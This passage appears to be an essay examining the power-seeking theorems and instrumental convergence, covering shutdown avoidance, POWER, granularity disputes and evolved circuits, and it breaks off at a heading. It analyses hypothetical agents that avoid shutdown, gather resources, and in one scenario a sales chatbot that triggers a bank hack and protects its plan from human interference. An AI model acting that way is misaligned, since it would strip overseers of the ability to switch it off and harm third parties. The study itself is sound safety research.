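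All this can happen while the goal is still to win one game. Once that game is over, the engine has no use for the threads or for staying on. Lifting the third restriction as well gives something like Omohundro's chess robot, which always has more games to win. Omohundro expects such a robot to keep backup copies of its data in different places and protect itself against intruders. He also argues that it would have a reason to run more copies of itself if they let it play more chess. For the one-game engine, a copy is useful only as a backup or a helper until checkmate. The broader goal makes the subgoals last longer and grow larger, but the open model and output are enough to produce them.

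### From engines to other optimisers

Chess engines have been superhuman for decades without seeking resources or survival, which could suggest that strong optimisation is not dangerous in itself. The best version of this argument is in Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University. According to the post, programmers define the space that a chess program searches, and the program's goal has no meaning outside that space. More computing power lets the program search the space better but not leave it, so by definition the program cannot rob a bank to win at chess.

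A stronger search doesn't by itself give a chess engine more kinds of action to choose from. Between versions 10 and 18, Stockfish gained 424 points at the shortest time control in the Computer Chess Index, and it still chooses only among legal moves. It seems a mistake to expect further gains to lead an engine to act outside the game without explaining how such actions would enter its search.

But the post also concedes that a program whose search includes actions outside the game can be expected to find the tactics Omohundro describes. Its example is a military drone that can identify and kill combatants and, if taught chess, might well kill its opponent. The post dismisses this case as begging the question, since it assumes a wider search space. That objection is fair against anyone who says ordinary chess programs are dangerous, but it doesn't show that systems deliberately given a wider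 search space would be safe, and the post gives no other reason to think so.

Chess engines are therefore guaranteed to be safe only while all three restrictions are in place. Lifting one may change little, as with the engine that controls its computer but knows only about the board. But that engine is safe only as long as it never learns about anything else, which is a much weaker protection than being unable to do anything but move a piece. The search method itself offers no protection. *Learning to Play* describes a second trend, away from tricks specific to one game and towards methods that work in many domains, so a designer could use many of the same methods to choose a robot's actions.

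The number of engines doesn't add much evidence that strong optimisers stay within bounds either. Banks's Fischer Random list alone has 55, by many different programmers, but all of them have the same three restrictions. They can't show which restriction matters most, or how an equally strong search would behave without those restrictions.

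## What the power-seeking theorems prove and assume about options

In a mathematical model, we can change an agent's options and hold everything else fixed, which we can't do when comparing existing chess engines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses such a model to prove that in many environments, most goals make it best for an agent to stay switched on and keep its options open. Later papers extended the result to less idealised agents. All of them make assumptions about the agent's options, and most also make assumptions about its goals.

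### How much an agent can do from a state

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. A *reward function*, R, gives each state a number and represents the agent's final goal. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *discount rate*, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how patient the agent is, since a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected total of discounted rewards, and V*(s, γ) is that total for an agent that starts in state s.

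Turner and colleagues define POWER as how well an agent can do from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor at the front converts a discounted total to the scale of a single reward. If every later state gave a reward of 0.5, the POWER of s would be 0.5 at any discount rate.

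An agent gains POWER in this sense by moving to a state from which it could do better, on average, at a range of goals. It doesn't need control over anyone else.

### Shutdown, a left room and a right room

The main example in the paper has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can shut down permanently, go into a room on the left, or go into a room on the right. Once it enters a room, it can't leave. Each room has an entrance and two further states. On the right, the agent can stay in either of these two for good. On the left, it can stay in one but has to leave the other after a single step.

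Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Shutdown then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. Inside the right room, POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Inside the left room, it is about 0.58 for a very patient agent, because if the better reward is in the state where the agent can't stay, the agent can collect it only on every other step.

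How often shutting down is best depends on the agent's patience. At γ = 0, the agent cares only about the next state. Shutdown and the two entrances are equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is best for a third of reward functions. As γ approaches 1, only the long-run average matters, and the share falls to about 24%. The options are the same in both cases, but the states deeper in the rooms matter only to an agent that looks far enough ahead.

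### What "most reward functions" means

These figures depend on how one draws the rewards. If the draw always put the whole reward on shutdown, shutdown would have the highest POWER. To avoid relying on one way of drawing rewards, Turner and colleagues take a set of rewards, rearrange them among the states in every possible way, and count how many rearrangements favour each choice. When they write that most reward functions favour going right over going left, they mean that for any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour right as favour left.

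For example, there are eight ways to put a reward of 1 on one of the eight states and 0 on the rest. Going left is best in three of them, going right in three, and shutting down in one. In the last, the reward is on the starting state, which the agent is about to leave, so all its choices are equally good. Each room is therefore best three times as often as shutdown, even though each goal concerns a single state, which is about as narrow a subject as a goal can have. The two rooms tie here, which the definition allows. Other sets of rewards break the tie in favour of the right, because the agent can stay in either state there.

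The main results, in simplified form, are:

1. One state tends to have more POWER than another if its options contain a copy of the other's. A copy is the same pattern of possible visits after swapping the labels of some pairs of states. The right room contains a copy of the left room, because the agent can do there everything it could do on the left, and can also stay in the second state.
2. One action tends to be better than another if the options that follow it contain a copy of the options that follow the other, and the agent has no other way to reach either set of states.
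3. An agent that maximises its average reward tends to end up in the larger of two sets of lasting outcomes, if the larger contains a copy of the smaller and the two don't overlap with the remaining outcomes.

The first two results hold at every discount rate, but Turner and colleagues admit that few environments have the exact symmetries these results require. The third applies more widely, but only to an agent that cares about the distant future as much as the present. It implies that for most reward functions, such an agent won't stay forever in any one state. The agent may still pass through that state, but it can't leave shutdown once it enters, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

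All three results assume a finite number of states and actions, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and an optimal policy.

### What one more option is worth

As a simplified case, suppose an agent cares only about its average reward and can either shut down or settle permanently in one of n other states. If the n + 1 rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so shutdown is best for a fraction 1/(n + 1) of reward functions, which shrinks as n grows. If the rewards are also uniform between 0 and 1, the best of the n other states has an expected reward of n/(n + 1).

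| Lasting states besides shutdown (n) | Share of reward functions for which shutdown is best | Expected reward in the best of the n states | Gain from one more state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

As n grows, more goals favour avoiding shutdown, but each new option adds less value. An agent with nine lasting states open to it gains only 0.009 on average from a tenth, so even a small penalty for getting the tenth can outweigh the gain. The model therefore gives a much better reason to expect agents to avoid losing all their options than to expect them to collect options without end.

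It also shows that one extra option is unlikely to change what an agent does under any particular goal. The tenth state is the best one for only one reward function in 11. For the rest, the agent does what it would have done without that state. Adding the state switches fewer than 1% of reward functions from favouring shutdown to favouring staying on.

The option with less POWER can be the better choice for most reward functions. In one small environment in the paper, going north keeps three lasting outcomes within reach, while going north-east keeps only two of them. North therefore has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3). But going north-east leads to those two outcomes sooner, so it is the better choice for two thirds of reward functions. As with Gallow's milk-fetcher, an agent with a specific goal often does best by going straight to it.

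### A thousand buttons that do the same thing

These are counts of distinct outcomes, not actions, so a thousand buttons that all lead to the same state give an agent no more POWER than one button.

Turner and colleagues give an extreme example of this, in which an agent has 10^(10^10) actions and only five possible end states. Half of its actions take it left, where it can easily reach either of two end states. The other half take it right, where there are three end states, but only one action leads to the second and only one to the third. For an optimal agent, right has more POWER, because the agent can get the best of three outcomes rather than the best of two. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find those two actions, so for that agent right offers only one outcome and left is better.

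Standard POWER therefore measures physically available options, including some that no real agent would discover. The paper's appendix defines another version, based on the best policy the agent knows. With uniform rewards, this version is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 once it has found the three easy end states, and 5/6 once it knows all five. The environment and the range of goals stay the same throughout, so the increase comes only from the agent learning what it can do.

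### Agents that aren't optimal

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They ask instead whether its decision-making procedure is *retargetable*, meaning that changing the procedure's settings can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another.

Their first example is Pac-Man, a maze game in which ghosts kill the player. Suppose the player can run into a ghost, or escape and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is worth 10 in two of them, and a piece of fruit is worth 10 in the other four. More generally, suppose that for any settings that lead to death, n different rearrangements would lead to survival, and that no two of these produce the same settings. At least n times as many settings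 then lead to survival as to death. The theorem doesn't cover a player that makes the same move whatever its settings are.

Which actions most settings favour depends heavily on whether the settings attach values to actions or to outcomes. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player begins with five actions. Suppose that four are fatal and the only safe one is to climb down a ladder. If the settings attach values to actions, most of them favour one of the four fatal actions. If they attach values to where the player ends up, most favour the ladder, because it is the only way to reach the rest of the game. The drive to survive thus comes from valuing outcomes when most outcomes require survival.

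The agent must also be able to find those outcomes. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of rewards can retarget it to treasure elsewhere. Algorithms that explore better can learn to leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable. In their view, the agents of 2022 were safe in this respect because they couldn't learn anything as complicated as resisting their designers, not because their goals gave them no reason to resist. Stockfish is similarly limited because no change of goal would lead it to acquire a computer.

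In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the goals an agent might have after training, its *training-compatible goals*, as all the reward functions for which its behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour was compatible with both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end.

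Training doesn't settle the rewards of states that the agent never visited, so rearranging them produces goals that are still compatible with training. Suppose the agent meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on, and let n be the number of states that it could go on to reach and then keep revisiting. A goal that favours shutdown must reward shutdown more than any of these n states. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of any one of the n states produces a goal that favours carrying on. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has n counterparts that don't, and a sufficiently patient agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of its training-compatible goals, or at least 90% when n is 9.

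Krakovna and Kramar list six assumptions. The agent learns a goal, and that goal is random among those compatible with its training. There are finitely many states and actions, no reward is negative, and the discount rate is high. The agent also can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

The assumptions of random choice and a complete break from training seem the most doubtful. If the agent had encountered shutdown in training, that experience would at least partly determine the reward for it. The CoinRun agent also didn't behave as if it had drawn random rewards for unfamiliar levels. When the coin was moved away from the end of the level, the agent ignored it and still ran to the end, so its goal was wrong but carried over consistently from training.

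### Taking resources and ranking options

These theorems concern shutdown and lasting outcomes. Turner and colleagues only conjecture, at the end, that agents would also accumulate resources. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that deals with resources directly. The model divides the universe into regions, and the agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for each region. The agent can sometimes get a "cheap lunch" from a region, a plan that always returns the resources it uses and sometimes yields more.

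Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent with no interest in a region loses nothing by taking actions there that return at least as many resources as they use, and that it will take resources from the region if it can put them to good use elsewhere. If the region's state can affect the agent's utility by at most c, the agent will still take the resources whenever using them elsewhere gains it more than c. The same comparison of gain against loss determines whether a theorem-prover should get a second computer.

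In their illustration, the regions consist of bits, and spoiling one bit releases enough energy to restore a bit elsewhere. If the agent gives one region a weight of 1 and another a weight of 3, each transfer from the first to the second loses 1 and gains 3, which harms people living in the first region. But as Thorstad points out, designers could give the human region the larger weight, and the agent would then bring resources in. The theorems assume that cheap lunches exist and that the agent can get at them. They show what an agent with open means would do, but give no reason to think that any particular system's means are open.

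Tarsney uses a more general model, a decision tree in which choices and chance events lead to one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent can have any utility function over the outcomes, with no discount rate. An option gives the agent more power if it makes available a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney then considers an agent with random utilities that aren't biased towards any outcome. If one option offers everything a second does and more, this agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would take some risk to get it.

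Survival roughly fits the first description, because an agent that stays alive could usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had died. Extra money or computing power comes close to the second, though Tarsney says this takes quite a bit of idealisation. Most real choices fit neither, because they open some possibilities and close others.

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could reliably predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two options. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each.

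| Agent | Expected utility if it rules out one outcome | Expected utility if it raises the chance of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with every outcome but one | 1 | 0.92 |
| Happy with only one outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The first agent needs protection from a disaster, and the second needs help to reach a rare success. Minsky's machine, whose only goal is a proof, is more like the second. No ranking of the two options by power would predict both agents' choices, so predicting what an agent will choose sometimes requires knowing something about what it wants as well as what it can do.

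An important exception is an agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because it would be in a good position whatever its goal. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be most predictive for AI systems with a good chance of getting that much power, and much less predictive for systems surrounded by strong rivals.

### From rearranged goals to actual agents

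Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of *premise shifting*, because their theorems support a different claim from the one the argument for catastrophe depends on. An agent can keep its options open without taking control of humanity, and taking control might even reduce its options, since there would be fewer people to deal with. An agent with more POWER is only better able to pursue whatever it wants, which could be a harmless goal such as saving the whales.

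This objection seems right about catastrophe, and Turner and colleagues themselves caution that they have not proved that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. But it has less force against a more modest claim about shutdown avoidance, which is already the behaviour that matters to anyone who wants to know whether a system will let people switch it off.

Thorstad's objection to rearranging goals goes deeper. An agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearranged versions of that goal. Thorstad gives the example of someone who could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the true moral values of these acts would favour something other than helping. That is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to harm her. (Thorstad also argues that replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states would reverse the count, an objection to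 how the model divides up the world.)

Thorstad suggests that the most natural defence of the count is that slightly different training could easily have given an agent one of the rearranged goals. The count itself doesn't establish this. Turner and Tadepalli expect different rewards in training to produce different internal goals, though they label this speculation. Krakovna and Kramar have a better answer because they rearrange only the rewards that training leaves open, but they still have to assume that training picks among the results at random. Counting rearrangements is a reasonable starting point when we know nothing about an agent's goal, but a poor guide when designers have chosen a goal and trained the agent on it in situations like those it will face.

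Turner has also changed position on the value of this work. In the doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) maintained that Minsky's machine "is not special" despite its narrow goal, and predicted that most possible objectives would give a highly intelligent AI system an incentive to take over the world. But one critic argued that optimal policies are the wrong thing to study, because finding one in anything like the real world would take infinite computing power. Such a policy is also more like a cheat sheet with the best answer to every situation than a skill. If some absurdly complicated series of actions would make an agent all-powerful, an optimal policy for most goals would start on it at once, even though no real agent would ever discover it.

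Turner at first replied that one has to understand the simple case before the realistic one. Turner later accepted the criticism and called not listening to it a serious error that had made the work much less useful. Turner now considers theorems about optimal policies practically irrelevant to alignment, but still sees some value in the mathematics when it concerns goals that a system represents internally and uses to plan. The outcomes to count are then those in the system's own model, which for Stockfish are chess positions.

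### A claim about means, ends or both?

The theorems support a claim about both means and goals. The shutdown results all depend on the agent's means, specifically on an imbalance in its options. Agents in these models tend to avoid shutdown because staying on leads to more distinct outcomes, and the tendency grows with the number of outcomes. The goal's subject can be very narrow, since a reward on just one of eight states was enough for each room to beat shutdown by three to one.

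But how far ahead an agent looks is part of its goal, and several of the results depend on it. Turner and colleagues' broadest theorem assumes an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, and Krakovna and Kramar's result assumes one that discounts future reward only slightly. Neither covers a system that cares only about the next ten minutes. Tarsney's model has no discount rate, but in it the agent's goal can determine which of two options counts as the more useful kind of power.

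The theorems also hold the options fixed and vary the goal. Settling whether open means are enough to make a system seek resources and survival would require the reverse, holding a narrow goal fixed and widening the options. Suppose a coffee robot's builders give a reward of 1 to the single lasting state in which the coffee is on the desk and the robot is off, and 0 to everything else. If the robot is sure to reach that state, it will deliver the coffee and switch itself off, however many other states the builders add. If it might fail, some of the added states could improve its chances, and it would have the same reason to use them that the theorem-prover has for getting a second computer.

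## How the description of states and actions changes the theorems' verdict

The theorems on power-seeking count distinct outcomes, so anyone applying them has to decide which outcomes are distinct. A coffee cup on the left of a desk and the same cup on the right could count as one state or two. The *granularity* of a model is how finely it divides the world into separate states and actions. Changing the granularity can reduce the predicted tendency to avoid shutdown from strong to moderate, or remove it altogether, even though the world and what the agent can do in it stay the same.

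### Four pixels and 50 steps

Turner shows this with a very small world. An agent looks at a black-and-white image through a webcam and plans 50 steps ahead. At each step it flips the color of one pixel. If it starts with the first pixel, it dies, which here means only that its later choices have no effect on what it sees. If it starts with the second pixel, it keeps control for all 50 steps.

Take an image with two rows of two pixels. An agent that dies sees one fixed sequence of images. An agent that starts with the second pixel has 49 flips left and four options each time, so the number of sequences it could see is

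4 × 4 × … × 4 = 4⁴⁹ ≈ 3 × 10²⁹

Suppose the agent's goal can give any score to any complete sequence of images. Swapping scores, as in Krakovna and Kramar's argument, turns each goal that favours dying into 4⁴⁹ goals that favour surviving. Dying is therefore better for at most about one in 3 × 10²⁹ of the rearranged goals.

If the agent cares only about the final image and whether it is still alive, the tendency to survive remains but is far weaker, because an enormous number of histories end in the same few images. Four pixels can form 16 images, and Turner puts the share of goals that favour surviving at 16/17, or 94%. That seems slightly too high, because the agent has to flip exactly one pixel at every step. After 50 flips, the number of black pixels is even if it started even and odd if it started odd, so the agent can reach only eight of the 16 images. This lowers the share to 8/9,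 or 89%. If the agent could skip a turn, it could reach all 16.

Finally, suppose the goal can also depend on the agent's own choices. A dead agent still picks a pixel at every step, though its choice has no effect, so there are now 4⁴⁹ histories after dying as well. Each goal that favours dying can be matched with one that favours surviving, so goals no longer tend to favour survival. Turner writes that the best behaviour for goals like these will tend to look like "random twitching".

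| What a goal can take into account | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Share of rearranged goals that favour surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the agent is alive | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The final image, and whether the agent is alive | 1 | 8 | At least 89% |
| The whole sequence of images | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | All but about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ |
| The images and the agent's own choices | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | 50% |

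Adding detail strengthens the tendency when it separates outcomes that only a surviving agent can choose between, and weakens it when it separates things a dead agent can still do. Merging states can also strengthen or weaken it. In another of Turner's small worlds, an agent can go left to one of two final squares or right to one of three. If each square's reward is random and independent, a patient agent goes right 60% of the time. Both squares on the left carry a triangle, and those on the right carry a circle or a star. If rewards depend only on the shape, there is one shape on the left and two on the right, so the agent goes right 67% of the time.

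The last row of the table matters most for instrumental convergence, because it suggests that the tendency comes from caring about outcomes. The same pattern appeared in Montezuma's Revenge, where most settings favoured survival only if they assigned values to outcomes.

Tarsney is more optimistic that the tendency would survive if agents also had preferences about their own actions. No option would then be certain to attract a random agent, since an agent might dislike some kind of action enough to refuse it whatever the benefit. But if we know nothing about the agent, a dislike of power-seeking is no more likely than a liking for it, so agents could still tend to seek power overall. This argument works if preferences about actions are added to preferences about outcomes, because the preferences about actions then cancel out on average and those about outcomes determine the overall tendency.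 In the pixel world, however, a goal can give every series of choices its own unrelated score, which leaves no separate preferences about outcomes to produce the tendency.

### A blog that nobody reads

Ofer, who discussed the theorems with Turner at length online, argued that a model can very easily end up including a record of the agent's actions, even though it may seem that no sensible model would.

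Ofer started from an example by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, about a student who can take a gap year or go straight to college. The gap year keeps every career open, including the few that need the extra year, so it leads to a state with more POWER. Ofer then supposed that the student describes every action in a blog that no one reads, and that the model includes the blog as part of the state. Two routes to the same job now lead to different states because the blog posts differ, so no two paths ever meet and the graph becomes a tree. If the student always has the same number of actions, the tree is regular, meaning that each state leads to equally many new ones. With independent random rewards, all the states the student could be in at a given time then have equal POWER, and the gap year loses its advantage.

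Turner called this a weird way to model the situation. Ofer replied that realistic detail has the same effect. If a state records the position of every atom, almost anything the agent does leaves a trace, so different series of actions lead to different states. Turner accepted that a world with reversible physics that the agent can fully observe works much like one with a log of the agent's actions.

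The blog is a poor counterexample for shutdown because a student who dies stops posting. For the two sides to balance, the log has to keep recording the agent's choices after someone has blown the agent up, and Turner pointed out that a security camera wouldn't do that. Ofer suggested instead imagining a robot in a box that can still move but can't affect anything outside, while the log still detects its movements. But Ofer had already agreed that the argument doesn't apply where an agent can lose its ability to influence the environment. The objection is therefore stronger against claims that agents will collect options than against claims that they will avoid being switched off.

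Ofer thought it made no sense that a log with no influence on anything could remove a tendency to survive. Turner's explanation is that adding the log changes the pool of goals but not how any particular agent behaves. An agent whose goal ignores the log avoids shutdown exactly as it did before, but a goal drawn at random in the new model almost always depends on what the log contains.

Most of those goals are very complicated. To reward one exact series of 50 flips, a goal has to specify one of four pixels 50 times, which takes 100 bits. Ofer proposed giving simpler goals more weight, arguing that people are more likely to encounter AI systems that have them. Turner doubted that this would settle the matter, since some goals about actions are also simple, such as flipping the first pixel every time. But Turner also expected that the goals people want to give AI systems have enough structure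 for instrumental convergence to appear in practice. That seems the right resolution, and it means that the count depends on an assumption about goals that isn't part of the theorems.

### Pac-Man's game-over screen

A blog can change the result, but Turner argues in *MDPs are not subjective* that this doesn't let anyone get any result by choosing the states to suit, a view he once held. An agent receives observations in one encoding, such as game screens, and sends out actions in another, such as numbers from 1 to 10. If what it sees next depends only on what it sees now and what it does, these two encodings and the way the environment responds determine the states, the actions and the links between them.

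Turner's example is Pac-Man at a point where it can run into a red ghost or turn away. The ghost ends the game, and a patient agent would then be stuck on one screen for good, so most reward functions favour turning away. A critic could object that the game-over screen is secretly five googolplex different states (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). That is factually wrong about the encoding, and it would require reward functions that can tell all those screens apart. Turner grants that if it were true, the best policies would tend to run straight into the ghost.

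The agent would also have to be able to choose which game-over screen it got. If five googolplex screens came up at random, the agent would face a single lottery with an average reward, which is no better on average than one screen.

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, agreed that the model is more or less fixed once someone has chosen the encodings, but replied that choosing them is itself subjective. Pac-Man could have just three states: the starting point, death by ghost, and living happily ever after. Turning away from the ghost would then lead to only one outcome, as dying does, and would no longer count as seeking power. Shimi still considered the three-state version too crude for playing the game well, and a version that includes an unread blog needlessly complicated. He expected the reasonable models in between to agree about power-seeking in most cases.

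Turner answered that there doesn't have to be one correct encoding. To predict what future AI systems will do, we need to know how the world responds to them, which encodings people are likely to build, and which rewards are likely with each encoding. Turner thought that no subjective choice remains once we know these things. This is a good answer for a finished system, but before anyone has built the system, the predictions can only be as good as the guesses about its design.

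Pac-Man is also an easy case. An agent need not make every distinction that its encoding allows. Two screens that differ by one pixel are different inputs, yet a trained agent may well treat them alike. The encoding of a large neural network's inputs may therefore do little to settle what the theorems predict about it.

### A chatbot that sells things

Ofer and Turner disagreed most sharply over a sales chatbot. Each conversation is a separate episode, and the state is everything both sides have written so far. The theorems' verdict then depends heavily on what happens to that text when the customer closes the browser window.

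Suppose the chatbot chooses between two messages at each of three turns, and its goal concerns the final transcript. The customer leaves at once after a pushy opening and stays after a polite one, always giving the same replies. If the transcript still records the chatbot's messages after the customer leaves, either opening leads to four possible transcripts, and goals don't tend to favour one over the other. If the transcript stops when the customer leaves, the pushy opening leads to only one. At least 80% of rearranged goals then favour the polite opening, because it keeps the conversation going.

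Turner and Ofer agreed that, with independent random rewards, POWER is the same in every state in the version where the record continues. Turner concluded that no subgoal is useful for most goals in that version. Ofer disagreed, arguing that a sufficiently capable chatbot might still manipulate the customer, take control of resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner replied that nothing is more capable than an optimal policy, and that optimal policies for the text-only model don't tend to do these things. Turner thought Ofer had switched from a model of a conversation to a model of the world without saying so.

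Ofer then spelled out the larger model, in which the state is the position of every atom on something like Earth and whatever the chatbot writes appears there by magic. The chatbot's reward is the money the customer pays over a long period. Some message might lead the customer to start a program that spreads across the internet, hacks a bank and sends enormous payments to the company. If such a message exists, an optimal chatbot will send it or do something at least as lucrative.

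Turner still saw no instrumental convergence, for two reasons. Ofer had described one reward function, while the thesis concerns most reward functions. And because the text appears by magic, nothing in this world can take away the chatbot's ability to write, so it has no power to gain or lose. Ofer pointed out that people could still stop the program the chatbot had set off, for example if someone at the bank noticed the payments. The chatbot would then have a reason to protect its plan, even though it had no need to protect itself.

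A real chatbot runs on a computer that people can switch off. Turner agreed that if a model included that possibility, or ways to gain resources, POWER would no longer be equal in every state. So they disagreed less about chatbots than about whether to count across many possible goals or examine a particular one.

For a chatbot with a known, narrow goal, Ofer's approach is more informative. The chatbot can physically send the same messages to the same customer in both models, but the options it represents are very different. A chatbot that models only text can't plan a bank hack, because its model contains no bank. Training could still reinforce manipulative messages that happened to bring in payments, just as it could reinforce useful computer commands in a chess engine that modeled only the board. A chatbot that models the customer's world could plan the hack. Whether it would do so depends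 on whether any message could cause the hack, whether the chatbot can find that message, and whether the extra money is worth the risk of losing an ordinary sale.

### Dreamland

Thorstad uses a similar change of description to argue against the theorems themselves. In Turner and colleagues' example with two rooms, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two states in one step but can never leave. Each state corresponds to something harmless inside the agent, such as counting sheep.

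If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Suppose a patient agent can settle permanently in any of nine states in the outside world, and each state's reward is drawn independently at random. If the only alternative is a single shutdown state, shutting down is best for 10% of reward functions. If the alternative is instead a Dreamland with 81 states, going there is best for 90% of reward functions, because Dreamland has 81 of the 90 states.

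Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two bad options. They can accept that agents would go to Dreamland, but then the danger isn't durable, as Thorstad puts it, because developers could remove it by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dreams are all much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply. But if a large network of states has no more appeal than one state, we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

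Even if agents would go to Dreamland, this removes less of the danger than Thorstad suggests. The count of 81 to nine applies to agents whose rewards depend on which dream they are having. Teaching the coffee robot about Dreamland would add states to its model, but the robot would have no reason to seek them because none of them puts coffee on the desk. Adding Dreamland would work on agents with random rewards for their internal states, but nobody is trying to build those.

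The better reply is therefore that the dreams are too similar to count separately. We can still count outcomes, but only those that the agent's goal distinguishes. Dreamland then counts as one outcome, and so do Pac-Man's five googolplex game-over screens. But the same test applies to the two rooms. Their states count separately only if we have some reason to think the agent values them differently, and the theorems assume this without justification.

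### The distinctions an agent makes

An agent's behaviour depends on which outcomes it values differently under its goal and which situations it can tell apart in its model when it plans.

A narrow goal may distinguish very few kinds of outcome. The theorem-prover's goal distinguishes only two, a proof and no proof. Adding the colour of the carpet or the contents of a blog to its model of the world gives it no new reason to act. But distinguishing between having one computer and having two can give it a new reason. If its model treats these as the same state, the theorem-prover can't take into account that a second computer would improve its chance of a proof, so it has no reason to get one. If its model separates them and includes a way to get from one to the other, the theorem-prover has a reason to get the second computer, even though its goal is as narrow as before.

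The description of outcomes also matters for Tarsney's results. One result concerns absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, which Tarsney calls arguably impossible "if outcomes are individuated finely enough". No robot could control the position of every molecule in a cup of coffee. But a coffee robot's goal doesn't depend on those positions, so the robot could have nearly all the power that is useful for its goal while having very little power in general.

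Tarsney's case for survival also relies on a fairly coarse description, in which staying alive and doing nothing has the same result as dying. If the description records whether the agent is on, the two results differ. The difference is irrelevant to most goals, but it matters for the coffee robot whose builders reward it only when the coffee is on the desk and the robot is off.

Judging a system by its developers' description of it is therefore risky. Developers who model an agent as only producing text could correctly prove that it has no tendency to seek power in that model. They would learn little from the proof about an agent that had learned to distinguish customers with bank accounts from those without. A coarse description also leaves the agent's physical options unchanged, and a search that tries actions on real hardware can find options missing from every model, including its own.

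## Evolved circuits: options the designers had not listed

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran a search that tested circuits on a real chip and kept the ones that worked best. The final circuit relied on physical effects that engineers normally design around. A few years later, a similar search for an oscillator produced a radio receiver. Both searches had narrow goals and involved no planning.

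### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of simple logic cells that software can rewire. The search could use a 10 × 10 block of cells in one corner of the chip. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell computed and where it sent its signals, giving 2¹⁸⁰⁰ (about 10⁵⁴²) possible settings.

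The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a steady output of 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson didn't provide one, or any parts outside the chip. A signal passes through a cell in under five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

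Thompson used a *genetic algorithm*, which improves designs through random variation and selection. It began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each string onto the chip, fed the chip five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the string by how much the chip's average output differed between the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 came from combining and slightly mutating earlier strings, with higher-scoring strings more likely to be parents.

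None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. By generation 220, the best one was basically copying its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope except for occasional spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and only 32 of the 100 did. Some of the 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed their values. He thought they might be acting through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling with neighbouring cells.

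The circuit also depended on its position on the chip and on temperature. Its score fell by about 7% in a different part of the same chip, though another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. It worked across the range of about 10°C present during the search, but its output became unsteady at 23.5°C and at 43°C.

In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter evolved an oscillator on a modern FPGA and found a stronger dependence on the individual chip. The oscillator gave no output on two other chips of the same model and ran at a completely different frequency on a third. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeats Thompson's task on modern hardware and reports a working circuit.

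### An oscillator that picked up radio signals

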